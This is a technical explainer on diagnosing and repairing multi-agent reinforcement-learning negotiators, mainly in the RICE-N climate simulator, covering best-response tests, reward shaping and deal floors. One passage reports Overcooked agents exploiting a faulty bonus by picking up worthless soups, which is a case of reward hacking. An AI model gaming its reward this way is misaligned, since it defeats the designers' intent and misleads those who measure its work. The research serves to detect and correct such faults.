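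The best safeguard is to try the method on agents with known weights. A researcher can train several agents in the same game with w set to 0, 0.5 and 1, then give them the same test offers as the agent under study. If the estimates for these agents are far from their true weights, the researcher can't trust the estimate for the agent under study.

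## Checking whether the agents have learned what their reward favours

An agent that accepts a deal when the rules let it refuse, and refusing would earn it more reward, has failed to learn what its reward favours. The regions in RICE-N seem to do this, since a region can refuse every commitment and its reward counts only its own consumption.

Learning can go wrong in several ways, and more training fixes only some of them. The most direct check is to retrain one agent while the others stay fixed and see whether it earns more reward, but this check misses some failures.

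### Too little training

A policy improves gradually, so a loss may disappear if training continues. Measuring how easy an agent is to exploit at different points in its training can help check this. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training opponents to beat it. These opponents won about 1.0 units per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 steps of training, but about 0.25 against versions trained for longer.

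More training can also lower payoffs. When Piche and colleagues trained language models to maximise their own payoffs in two coin- and item-splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy agents, then fell back to the greedy level. A researcher should therefore look at the whole training curve, not only its end. In RICE-N, results hardly changed between 10,000 and 40,000 episodes, so longer training alone probably wouldn't remove the economic loss.

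The order in which agents learn skills may matter more. A region has to learn how to save, trade and mitigate while it is also learning to negotiate. Jiralerspong and Gidel suggest starting with regions that already know the economy and then training them to negotiate.

Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar approach in a simulated economy with 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government. The consumers trained first, while prices and wages were fixed, then the firms started training, and finally the government. Without these stages, the economy collapsed to almost no activity much more often. If staged training also reduced the loss in RICE-N, that would suggest the regions had been trying to learn too much at once.

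### Working out which decision mattered

An agent's reward depends on many decisions, including those of other agents, so a good action can be followed by a poor result. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the noise in what one of N agents learns from:

variance ≈ own exploration + (N − 1) × exploration of each other agent

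If 27 agents contribute equally, the variance is 27 times what it would be for one agent alone, so an agent needs about 27 times as many episodes to estimate the effect of its actions equally well. This formula assumes that all agents share one reward. In RICE-N, other regions add noise only to the extent that they affect a region's own consumption, for example through trade.

A shared reward can teach an agent to avoid a good action. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents try new actions at the same time and their shared reward is 5 lower than usual. Agent 1's new action would have raised the reward by 5 on average if agent 2 had behaved as usual, while agent 2's would have lowered it by 5. If both agents get the same credit, −5, agent 1 becomes less likely to repeat its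 good action.

The CORA method gives agent 1 a credit of 2.5 and agent 2 a credit of −7.5. The credits still add up to −5, but agent 1 is now more likely to repeat its action. CORA sets credits by estimating what each coalition (any subset of the agents) would have gained from its actions if the other agents had behaved as usual. It then tries to give the coalition's members at least that much credit in total. This isn't always possible, so CORA keeps the largest shortfall small.

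The number of coalitions doubles with each extra agent and exceeds 134 million for 27 agents, so CORA evaluates only a sample. In a game with five agents, sampling 10 or 15 of the 30 coalitions was enough for competitive results. CORA also did better than two standard methods in all the StarCraft and football tasks tested, and in all but one of the simulated robot tasks.

*COSAC* (2026) reports a modest gain from giving each agent its own credit. Agents placed pegs on a board and shared a reward for the pegs in the right holes. The area under the training curve, which is larger when agents learn faster, was 0.944 for COSAC and 0.892 for a method that gives every agent the same credit. When the pegs sometimes landed slightly off target, the figures were 0.909 and 0.879.

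Reducing noise helped much more in a negotiation game. Piche and colleagues had their agents play Trust-and-Split several times with the same private hands, then compared each game's return with the average of the others, so that differences in return came from the agents' choices instead of their hands. Agents trained this way earned 41.3 per round, against 27.0 without the comparison. Greedy agents earn about the same, 27.5, but the agents that earned 27.0 had barely learned anything, so one can't tell from the payoff alone whether agents are greedy or their learning has stalled.

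The main difficulty for a region in RICE-N is that, early in training, a single rejection rarely lowers its commitment. Methods that reduce noise might help with this. Methods that divide a team's reward among agents wouldn't help much, because each region already has its own reward.

### Safe choices learned from random partners

An agent can also learn to avoid a good action because its partners weren't ready for it. Researchers call this relative over-generalization. The standard example is the climbing game, which *QSIM* (2026) uses to test learning algorithms. Two agents choose at the same time, and both receive the number in the table:

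| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B | Agent 2 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent 1 picks B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best outcome is 11, but the agents learn to pick options that together earn them 5. If agent 2 picks at random, agent 1 averages 3.7 from A, −7.7 from B and −6.3 from C, so it learns to pick A. Agent 2 learns to pick C because that is its only option with a positive average when agent 1 picks at random.

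Agent 2 can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to B. Agent 1 then switches to B too, and they earn 7. They get stuck there because neither can improve on 7 by changing its action alone. If agent 1 tried C while agent 2 still picked B, both would get −30. As long as agent 2 picks only A or B, agent 1 has a reason to pick C only if agent 2 picks A more than 77% of the time.

In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained agents on 25 rounds of this game. Two standard algorithms scored 175, or 7 per round, a third scored 150, and the researchers' own method scored the maximum of 275. Their method ignores results that are worse than expected, so an agent doesn't give up on an action when its partner's move led to a poor result.

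They also tested a game in which the agents earn 10 per round if they coordinate well and 2 if they settle for the safe choice. When the penalty for failing to coordinate was zero, every algorithm earned 10 per round. When the penalty was 25 or more, the standard algorithms earned only 2, though the best outcome was still 10. Two methods designed to increase exploration also failed.

*Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a different approach, in which agents repeatedly adjust their planned actions to one another before acting. In one task, particles had to reach a landmark together and lost reward if one arrived alone. Agents using this method scored 4.76, while none of the five other methods scored above zero. The advantage depends on the difficulty of the task. In the easiest version of another game, the method scored 9.60 and the best alternative 9.54, but in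 the hardest version, the scores were 9.71 and −0.07.

These results come from games in which all agents share a reward. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats optimistic learning as a form of risk-seeking. Risk-seeking could be dangerous in a negotiation between self-interested agents, because an agent that ignores bad results ignores its losses from bad deals. It could still learn to refuse from the times when refusing went better than expected, but it would lose half the evidence.

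Over-generalization might explain why regions in RICE-N miss a deal that would benefit them all, but not why they accept deals that are worse than refusing. Refusing doesn't depend on a partner's cooperation, so bad experiences with random partners should make refusing more attractive.

### Self-play that ends in mutual defection

Agents can also learn to respond well to one another and still earn little. Jiralerspong and Gidel showed this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using the same type of learning algorithm as RICE-N. In their example payoffs, two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent could see only the previous round.

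In self-play, the agent soon learned to defect every time, probably because its partner's choices at the start of training hardly depended on earlier rounds. Against such a partner, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in every round, whatever the partner does. Once both agents always defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

This game has better equilibria. In one, both agents play tit-for-tat, cooperating if the other agent cooperated in the previous round and defecting otherwise. They would then earn 4 per round instead of 1, but they didn't learn this solution through self-play.

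The outcome can also vary between training runs. Even with Advantage Alignment, which is designed to encourage reciprocity, two of the eight seeds that Piche and colleagues trained ended in greedy play. Practice against older versions of the agent raised average payoffs in their item-splitting game from 82.7 to 111.4. But without the Advantage Alignment term, agents that practiced this way earned only 83.5, close to the greedy level of 82.5.

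### Why a known last round can undermine cooperation

Jiralerspong and Gidel also warn that a fixed number of rounds can make cooperation harder. Suppose two agents know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 20 times. In round 20, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can predict this in round 19, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to round 18 and every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, rules out cooperation from the start for perfectly rational agents.

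Jiralerspong and Gidel propose drawing the number of rounds at random, so that agents never know which round is the last. The evidence that this matters for learning agents is weak. Piche and colleagues found no difference between fixed and random lengths when they trained language models, and Jiralerspong and Gidel's own self-play agents learned to defect even though their game had no fixed end. Cooperation can therefore fail without a known last round, and removing the known last round may not be enough to restore it.

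Regions in RICE-N mitigated more with negotiation than without it. Backward induction and mutual defection would both lead selfish regions to mitigate too little, so neither explains the 8% loss, even though RICE-N has a fixed length of 20 steps.

### Learning to cooperate with anyone

Jiralerspong and Gidel got the opposite result when they trained an agent against a fixed tit-for-tat partner. The agent learned to cooperate whatever had happened in the previous round, and both agents earned a high payoff.

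This was a good response to that partner. Tit-for-tat never exploits a cooperator, and after a defection, one round of cooperation is enough to make it cooperate again. With the example payoffs, the agent gets 0 instead of 1 in that round, but then earns 4 per round instead of 1. Cooperating after every outcome is the best policy whenever the discount factor is above 0.25.

The agent's weakness appears only when it meets a different partner. A partner that always defects would earn 5 per round and leave the agent with 0, when the agent could get 1 by defecting too. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy rational if it is optimal with at least one possible partner. Unconditional cooperation meets that standard but is still easy to exploit.

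A negotiating agent can develop the same weakness. If its training partners make only fair offers, accepting every offer is optimal, so training gives it no incentive to refuse. It will then accept a bad offer from a new partner. A researcher can detect this by comparing the agent's payoff when it negotiates with its training partners to its payoff with new ones.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) finds that cooperation often breaks down with new partners, partly because some agents free-ride during training. Agents that learned to be cautious about how partners might behave cooperated more reliably with unfamiliar ones. Trouble with new partners can't explain the loss in RICE-N, where the regions earned less even with the partners they had trained with.

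### The best-response test

The best-response test checks whether an agent could earn more if all the others kept behaving as before. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is an ordinary single-agent problem, so standard algorithms apply.

Jiralerspong and Gidel recommend the test for RICE-N. A researcher could run it as follows:

1. Freeze all the trained policies and record each agent's average reward and payoff over many episodes.
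2. Choose one agent and retrain it from several random seeds. Some runs should start from its current policy and others from scratch.
3. Select the best retrained policy, then compare it with the original policy in new episodes. Using the same episodes to select and evaluate it would exaggerate the gain.
4. Restore the original policy and repeat the process for every other agent.
5. Do the same for a random sample of coalitions, retraining their members together while everyone else stays frozen.

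Testing each of the 27 regions with five seeds takes 135 training runs. Adding every pair would require another 351 tests, so Jiralerspong and Gidel suggest sampling coalitions.

In RICE-N, as Rawat notes, all regions share the weights of a single neural network, so updating those weights would change every region's behavior. The researcher should therefore give the region under test its own copy of the network and leave the original unchanged for the other 26.

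Curry and colleagues had a similar setup but retrained all agents of one type together. This is a different test, since a change that helps one consumer may not help if all consumers make it. Average consumer utility sometimes fell during retraining, probably because consumers were competing for a limited supply of goods.

### What a gain shows

If retraining raises an agent's reward, the agent had not learned its best response, and the policies were not in equilibrium. The researcher should then look at what the retrained agent does differently. If it refuses far more deals and earns more, accepting too many deals was part of the problem.

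The size of the gain matters because no trained agent is perfect. At the end of training, Curry and colleagues found possible gains of less than 3% for consumers, 10% for firms and 1% for the government, as a share of what each had gained during training. The gains were much larger halfway through training.

A gain could also just mean that the agent needed more practice. To check, the researcher can continue the original training, with every agent still learning, for as many episodes as the retraining took. If the loss also disappears with this extra training, the agents needed more practice. If only the retrained agent improves, learning alongside 26 changing partners was probably the obstacle.

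One agent's gain doesn't mean the group could do better. In Moll-Elsborg and colleagues' study, a country that reduced its climate effort gained at the others' expense, and a retrained agent may gain in the same way.

### Why finding no gain is weaker evidence

Retraining may miss an improvement that exists. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) points out that a learned best response gives only a lower bound on the possible gain. In two small games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate the exact gain, their neural network found 86% to 97% of it. In a larger poker game, the network found only 69% against an opponent that used the very simple strategy of always calling.

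In RICE-N, a single refusal often changes nothing, so the retrained region may get stuck for the same reason as the original. The researcher should therefore start some retraining runs from a policy that already refuses everything.

Poor equilibria also pass the best-response test. If two agents always defect, neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour, although both could earn four times as much if they cooperated. When Curry and colleagues removed the export market from their simulated economy, most training runs ended with very low wages and little work or production. These outcomes passed the test, as did a run with much higher welfare. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes an extreme case in which all players make prearranged moves and unite against anyone who deviates. These players would be hard to exploit even though they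 would not be good at the game.

Retraining the members of a coalition together can reveal these equilibria if they train on their combined reward. Two defectors that retrain together on their individual rewards would probably learn to defect again. With the combined reward, they can learn to cooperate, which earns each of them 4 instead of 1. The researcher should then check that every member gained, because the total can rise even when one member loses.

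### Telling a learning failure from a shared objective

A self-interested agent that hasn't learned to refuse and an agent with a shared objective may accept the same deals. To tell them apart, a researcher can run the best-response test twice, retraining the agent first on its original reward and then on its payoff alone.

Suppose agent 1 accepts deal B from the earlier example, which leaves it 1 unit worse off than no deal. If its reward is its own payoff, it should learn to refuse in both versions of the test. If its reward is fully shared, which favours deal B, retraining on that reward should leave its choice unchanged, while retraining on its own payoff should teach it to refuse.

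| Retraining on the original reward | Retraining on payoff alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and payoff both rise | Payoff rises | The agent had not learned what its reward favors |
| No gain in reward | Payoff rises and the original reward falls | The reward favors the sacrifice |
| Reward rises but payoff falls further | Payoff rises | The reward favors an even larger sacrifice than the agent was making |
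| No gain in reward | No gain in payoff | The rules or the other agents leave it no better option, or the retraining failed |

Both causes can contribute to the same loss, as they did when greedy partners exploited the shared-reward agents in Trust-and-Split. Retraining those agents on the same reward could recover only the part of the loss caused by poor learning. Recovering the rest would require a different reward.

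In RICE-N, a region's reward already measures its own consumption, so one version of the test is enough. For example, if region 3 lost reward because it hadn't learned to refuse, retraining only that region should raise its reward from 2.8 to at least about 3.6, the level it reached without negotiation.

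## Changing the reward

In RICE-N, each region's reward already counts only its own consumption, so there is no concern for others to reduce and no bonus for agreeing to remove. At most, a new reward could help the regions learn to refuse. When the reward itself favors a loss, changing it is the most direct repair. The right change depends on the fault:

| Fault | Change to the reward |
|---|---|
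| Agents have not learned what their reward favors | Add potential-based shaping, which can speed up learning without changing which policy is best |
| The weight on others is so high that agents accept losing deals | Lower the weight |
| The weight on others is so low that agents get stuck in mutual defection | Raise it just enough to make cooperation worthwhile |
| A bonus, or a low score for no deal, makes any agreement attractive | Remove the bonus, score no deal at the walk-away payoff, and penalize deals below it |

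### Shaping that keeps the best policy the same

Most reward shaping can change which policy is best, as a bonus for closing deals does. Potential-based shaping avoids this by taking back later whatever it pays out now. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When an agent moves from situation s to situation s′, the training algorithm adds this to its reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

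Here γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of three steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent can't affect because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same holds for each agent's best response to the others, so the Nash equilibria don't change either. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) traces the single-agent result to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues, and its extension to Nash equilibria to a 2011 paper by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko.

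In the earlier example, a bonus of 2 for closing any deal raised agent 1's score for deal B from 3 to 5, above the 4 it gets for no deal. Suppose the designer instead sets the potential to 2 once the agents sign a deal and to 0 otherwise. Without discounting, agent 1 gains 2 when it signs and loses 2 when the episode ends. Deal B scores 3 again, so agent 1 should refuse it.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't correct a reward that favors a sacrifice. If agent 1 has a fully shared reward, it scores deal B above no deal, regardless of which potential the designer adds.

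In one of Urgun and Gungor's experiments, two agents had to collect food together, and each received a hand-written reward of roughly this form for approaching the nearest food. Averaged over training, these agents scored nearly twice as much as agents rewarded only for the food, because they learned faster. By the end, they scored 0.66 out of 1, against 0.70 for the others, a difference well within the variation between runs.

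In RICE-N, a region's shaping potential could fall with each costly commitment it accepts and rise back to zero when the agreements expire. Each acceptance would then bring an immediate penalty, even if other commitments already held the region at the top level. But the later rise would refund the penalties and leave the full return unchanged, so this would help only if the algorithm learns partly from immediate rewards. Shaping can also change which of several equilibria the agents reach, and the new one may be better or worse.

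### Choosing the weight on others

If an agent accepts losing deals because its reward puts too much weight on others, the designer can lower that weight. Agent 1 prefers deal B to no deal only when w is above 0.2, so any lower weight should make it refuse. But a weight that low may prevent cooperation in other situations.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever its partner does in a single round, an agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, and its partner gets 4 less. Cooperating therefore earns more reward once w, the weight on the partner's payoff, is above 1/4. This is true even against a partner that defects, where the cooperator gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1. No fixed weight makes an agent cooperate with cooperators but not with defectors in this game. Greedy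 partners exploited the shared-reward agents in Trust-and-Split in much the same way.

A designer who wants cooperation can at least avoid using more weight than necessary. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), Willis and colleagues study agents that commit to giving one another a share of their future rewards. They show that a large enough share from every agent always resolves a social dilemma, and they calculate the smallest share that suffices. They also let each agent give different amounts to different partners, and find the arrangement that transfers the least.

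In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the minimum share to give away is 20%. An agent that defects against a cooperator then keeps 80% of its payoff of 5, which is 4, the same as it gets from mutual cooperation. If both agents give away slightly more than 20%, cooperating is better whatever the other does.

If the transfer exists only in the training reward, an agent that cooperates with a defector still gets a payoff of 0. The cooperator gets 1 if the defector actually hands over 20% of its 5, which is as much as the cooperator would have had by defecting. Real payments need an agreement between the agents, so they are part of the protocol.

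Sharing rewards also works only if cooperation increases the total reward. In RICE-N, heavy mitigation by every region seems to reduce total consumption within the century, so even regions with fully shared rewards would have little reason to choose it.

### Finding and replacing a faulty bonus

Urgun and Gungor developed a way to find bonuses that reward the wrong behavior. They tested it mainly in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup. In the layout they studied most closely, a counter separates the cooks, and one must pass ingredients to the other. The team earns a reward of 20 for delivering a three-onion soup and nothing for any other soup.

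Cooks trained only on this reward never delivered a valid soup, probably because they almost never made one by chance. The game therefore includes smaller bonuses: 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for fetching a dish when it is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. The last bonus is faulty because it also rewards picking up worthless soups. Cooks trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All were worthless, and 386 contained a single onion.

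To find such faults, the researchers replay a recorded situation twice. In one replay, a cook performs the unwanted action while its partner stays still, and in the other, both stay still. The gap is the cook's reward in the first replay minus its reward in the second. If the gap is positive, the cook gets more reward for the unwanted action than for doing nothing.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a large language model, then used these measurements to rewrite the reward in two rounds. In each round, it wrote two versions, and the researchers trained cooks on both. The version that produced the highest task return, which excludes bonuses, became the starting point for the next round.

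| Reward | Gap for starting an incomplete soup | Gap for picking up a worthless soup | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Round 1: penalties for both actions | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Round 1: shared credit for placing ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Round 2: pickup gap corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Round 2: pickup gap corrected, credit for the supplier | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 |

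Penalizing both actions removed the faulty incentive, but the cooks then delivered nothing. They started to succeed only when both received credit for useful ingredients in the pot. This version also added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early. The pickup gap was still slightly positive, but this small fault did little harm once the cooks had a better way to gain reward.

Each figure in the table comes from one training run, so the differences between the last three rows may be due to chance. With five new seeds, the final reward averaged 87.2 (standard deviation 27.4), compared with 65.6 for a hand-written reward that shared the built-in bonuses equally and 37.3 for a reward the same language model wrote without the gap measurements. When training lasted twice as long, the final reward reached 168.0 and a simpler method of writing rewards with the language model reached 163.1,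 so much of the final reward's advantage was faster learning.

Changing who received the credit had an even larger effect. The researchers kept the team's total bonus the same but gave all of it to the cook who performed the rewarded action. The return fell to 0.4 with the hand-written reward, and a similar change to the final reward also brought it to 0.4. With the final reward, useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode because the supplier no longer earned anything for passing ingredients.

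The same comparison would work for a negotiator, with signing a losing deal as the unwanted action and walking away as doing nothing. With a bonus of 2 for any deal, agent 1's gap for deal B is 5 − 4 = +1, and without the bonus it is 3 − 4 = −1. But the Overcooked result is a reason not to simply delete the bonus. If agents rarely reach a good deal by chance, they may stop making deals altogether, so the designer may need to reward progress towards good deals instead. When a deal has later consequences, the gap must compare whole returns, because immediate rewards don't include them.

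### Language models that learn to accept any deal

When researchers train language models to negotiate, they often score a deal by the share of the available gains that the model captures, and score a failure to agree as 0. This reward is right if every possible deal is worth at least as much as no agreement, since a small gain is better than none. But if the model's user has an alternative that is better than some of the possible deals, the model learns to accept deals that are worse than that alternative.

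*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in two models trained to bargain over prices. Training on example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate again but lost part of the improvement in price. The researchers blame a reward that did not distinguish sensible refusals from irrational acceptances. They suggest penalizing deals that leave the model worse off, and teaching it to respect its limits before teaching it to get better prices.

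*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also used such a penalty. Its buyer scored −1 if it offered more than its budget and 0 if it made no deal. With training, the share of test negotiations in which it went over budget fell from 10.35% to 0.10%. Its average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77, and the share of possible deals it closed rose from 73% to 92%. Penalizing bad deals therefore doesn't have to reduce the number of deals. During training, though, the buyer went through a phase of opening so low that sellers walked away, and a researcher who had stopped then might have blamed the reward for the lost deals.

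*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses a similar reward for sellers. A sale at cost scores 0, the same as no sale, and a sale below cost scores −1.

These penalties protect a budget or a cost, which may differ from the walk-away payoff. Suppose a buyer has a budget of $50 but could get the same item elsewhere for $40. Walking away is worth $10 to this buyer, and a deal at $45 is worth only $5. A reward that scores no deal as 0 still favors the $45 deal. The designer can fix this by scoring no deal at $10, on the same scale as the deals.

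Two other designs provide less protection. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a buyer in one of six training environments scores 0 for paying more than its limit, the same as for no deal, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer walking away to overpaying. Training raised its average score from 0.17 to 0.84, but the score doesn't distinguish missed deals from overpayments among the remaining failures.

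In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a seller receives a fixed penalty if it reaches no deal and a smaller one if the negotiation runs long. Both penalties can help a model learn to finish negotiations, but they also push it to concede, just as a bonus for agreement does.

### Setting a floor under deals

A price negotiation has a natural limit, such as the seller's cost. When agents divide several kinds of items, there may be no such limit, and a model can earn a little reward from even a very poor split. *The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous submission to the language-processing conference EMNLP, proposes a minimum payoff for these cases. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model with two different rewards. The first was the model's payoff as a share of its maximum possible payoff. The second was the same, except that any deal giving the model less than 40%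 of its maximum scored −0.5. Failing to reach a deal scored 0 under both.

In Deal or No Deal, an item-splitting game, the agent without a floor closed 90% of deals against the model it trained with and captured 55% of its maximum payoff in those deals. The agent with a floor closed 78% and captured 70%. These shares exclude failed negotiations, so they overstate the improvement. The table below includes the failures. It shows results against GPT-5.4, which neither agent trained against, in Deal or No Deal and in CaSiNo, where two campers divide supplies. The last two columns are calculated from the reported deal rates and shares.

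| Game | Reward | Deals closed | Average share per deal | Average payoff if no deal is worth 0 | Average payoff if no deal is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | No floor | 98% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Deal or No Deal | Floor | 87% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| CaSiNo | No floor | 96% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| CaSiNo | Floor | 77% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

In CaSiNo, the floor lowers the agent's average payoff if the agent has no alternative to a deal, but raises it if the alternative is worth 0.4. An agent with a floor above its true walk-away payoff refuses deals that would benefit it. The fixed floor of 40% is therefore a crude substitute for the walk-away payoff, which differs between users and can change during a negotiation. The researchers suggest a floor that adapts to the items and the opponent.

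The reported overall advantage is also hard to attribute to the floor. The average share was 0.69 with the floor and 0.57 without it, but the largest gain, from 0.47 to 0.80, came from an Amazon price-bargaining task in which both agents had the same reward. Against GPT-5.4, both agents captured almost nothing in that task. The gain may have come from a habit of refusing bad splits that carried over to prices, or from chance differences between the two training runs. Several runs with each reward would show how much of the difference comes from the floor.

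### Who gains from social preferences

Social-preference rewards account for other agents' results more flexibly than a fixed weight does. Researchers usually judge these rewards by the total payoff, which can rise even when one agent ends up worse off.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for others with a preference for equality. For two agents, the reward is

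(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on the agent's own return, and a smaller ρ puts more emphasis on equality. With α and ρ both at 1/2, for example, a split of 16 and 4 scores the same as one of 9 and 9, even though its total is higher.

They tested this reward in Cleanup, a game in which agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Cleaning earns nothing. The paper gives the total and an equality index, from which one can estimate what each of the two agents earned per episode:

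| Reward | Total | Better-off agent | Worse-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Fully shared | 180 | 175 | 5 |
| Inequality penalty | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| Concern for others plus equality | 310 | 190 | 120 |

The fully shared reward raised the total by half, but the worse-off agent earned less than it had under selfish rewards. In all ten runs, one agent cleaned while the other ate most of the apples. With the combined reward, both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs and both earned more. The individual figures are estimates from averages over these runs, and the results for the inequality penalty varied especially widely.

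The combined reward also did best in Harvest, where agents must leave enough apples for more to grow. In that comparison, which used a single seed, its total was about 720, against 490 for selfish agents, and the two agents' shares were nearly equal.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes the need to know other agents' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies that model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate how well they are doing. This would be useful in negotiations where payoffs are private, if the agents value similar things.

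Their results show the same conflict between the total and the individual. In a version of Cleanup with five agents, those that had access to one another's true rewards and counted them in their own collected the most apples, about 1,530 in total. But the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that estimated the others' rewards and were penalized for inequality collected about 12% less in total, but they shared the work equally and averaged 270 apples each. The inequality penalty failed when agents could see only part of the map, because they misjudged who was ahead.

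In another of their games, Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever for the others to leave. An agent loses 1 for pulling and gets 10 for leaving. Selfish agents never pull the lever, so they all get 0. Agents with social preferences can reach the best total of 17, but then three agents get −1 and two get 10. If two agents are already pulling, a third who joins them loses 1 and gains the others 20 in total, so a weight of just over 0.05 on that total makes pulling worthwhile.

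The researchers found that the same agents pulled the lever in every episode, and that these agents would have been better off if nobody had cooperated. Giving each agent a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes spread this loss among the agents, but their total reward fell to about a quarter of the best possible.

In Mehta and Shah's *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), two agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery for both of them. The agent that chooses incurs a guilt penalty if the lottery goes badly for its partner. Their total payoff fell from 22.7 without guilt to 18.4 with a penalty based on human data, while the average difference between their payoffs fell from 2.5 to 1.6. Taken literally, these figures mean that even the worse-off agent earned less, about 8.4 instead of 10.1.

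But the totals probably include the penalty. With a weaker penalty, the agents behaved almost as they did without guilt, yet their total fell by 2.3, close to the 2.1 deducted in penalties. If the stronger penalty was also included in its total, the agents' payoff fell by only about 1.4. Each result comes from one training run, and the human data are too noisy to show that the guilt effect differs from zero. The experiment supports reporting payoff and reward separately more than it supports any particular guilt penalty.

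### Rewarding agents for taking turns

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies agents that decide when to run household appliances. Power costs more when many people use it at once. In the paper's simplest example, two consumers prefer the same time. If both run their appliances then, each pays $500. If one moves to a later time, each pays $250, but the one that moves also bears an inconvenience valued at $300. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $800, but the one that moves is $50 worse off. If they take turns moving, the average cost to each is $400.

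The researchers add a bonus that an agent earns only if three conditions hold: it gave up its best option to lower the price for others, its own cost was below average, and everyone else's cost was too. This resembles a floor, because the agent gets no bonus for cooperation that leaves it worse off than usual. In a simplified version of the game where moving costs an agent 1.5 and staying costs nothing, the bonus led agents to take turns, which reduced their average cost by about 25%, from 1 to 0.75.

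The two agents don't benefit equally, because the agent that moves first pays earlier. With a discount factor of 0.95, its average cost is 0.77, against 0.73 for the other. With a discount factor of 0.51, the costs are 0.99 and 0.51, so nearly all of the gain goes to the agent that moves second. Agents with the bonus are more likely to move first, so those without it gain more when the discount factor is low. The researchers report that both agents still paid less than they would have if neither had the bonus. But by their cost formula, an agent that moves first pays more than 1 when the discount factor is below 0.5, so a bonus that gets it to take turns makes it accept a loss.

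### The risk of making agents too selfish

The main objection to lowering w, the weight on others, is that selfish agents may all end up poorer, including the one the change was meant to protect. The experiments above support this. Selfish agents earned nothing in Escape Room, did little of the cleaning in Cleanup, and earned about half as much as agents with a shared reward in Trust-and-Split.

The experiments with language models seem to show the opposite. When Bergemann and colleagues had five leading models play 15,000 negotiations, the model that combined high opening demands with careful concessions got both the largest share and the most deals. The most accommodating model did worst as a buyer on both measures. The buyer with a budget also learned to pay lower prices and close more deals when it was trained on its own payoff. But only one side learned in the training experiments. If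 both sides had learned to open aggressively, they might have reached fewer deals.

A floor protects an agent without making it indifferent to others. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has w = 0.5, but scores −5 whenever its own payoff is below 1, which is what it gets if nobody cooperates. Its rewards are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 6 | −5 |
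| Agent defects | 5 | 1.5 |

The agent now does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector, which no fixed weight could achieve. But mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again, alongside mutual cooperation, so the result depends on what the agents learn. They may need a temporary bonus or practice with cooperative partners to reach mutual cooperation. None of these studies tested a weight on others combined with a floor.

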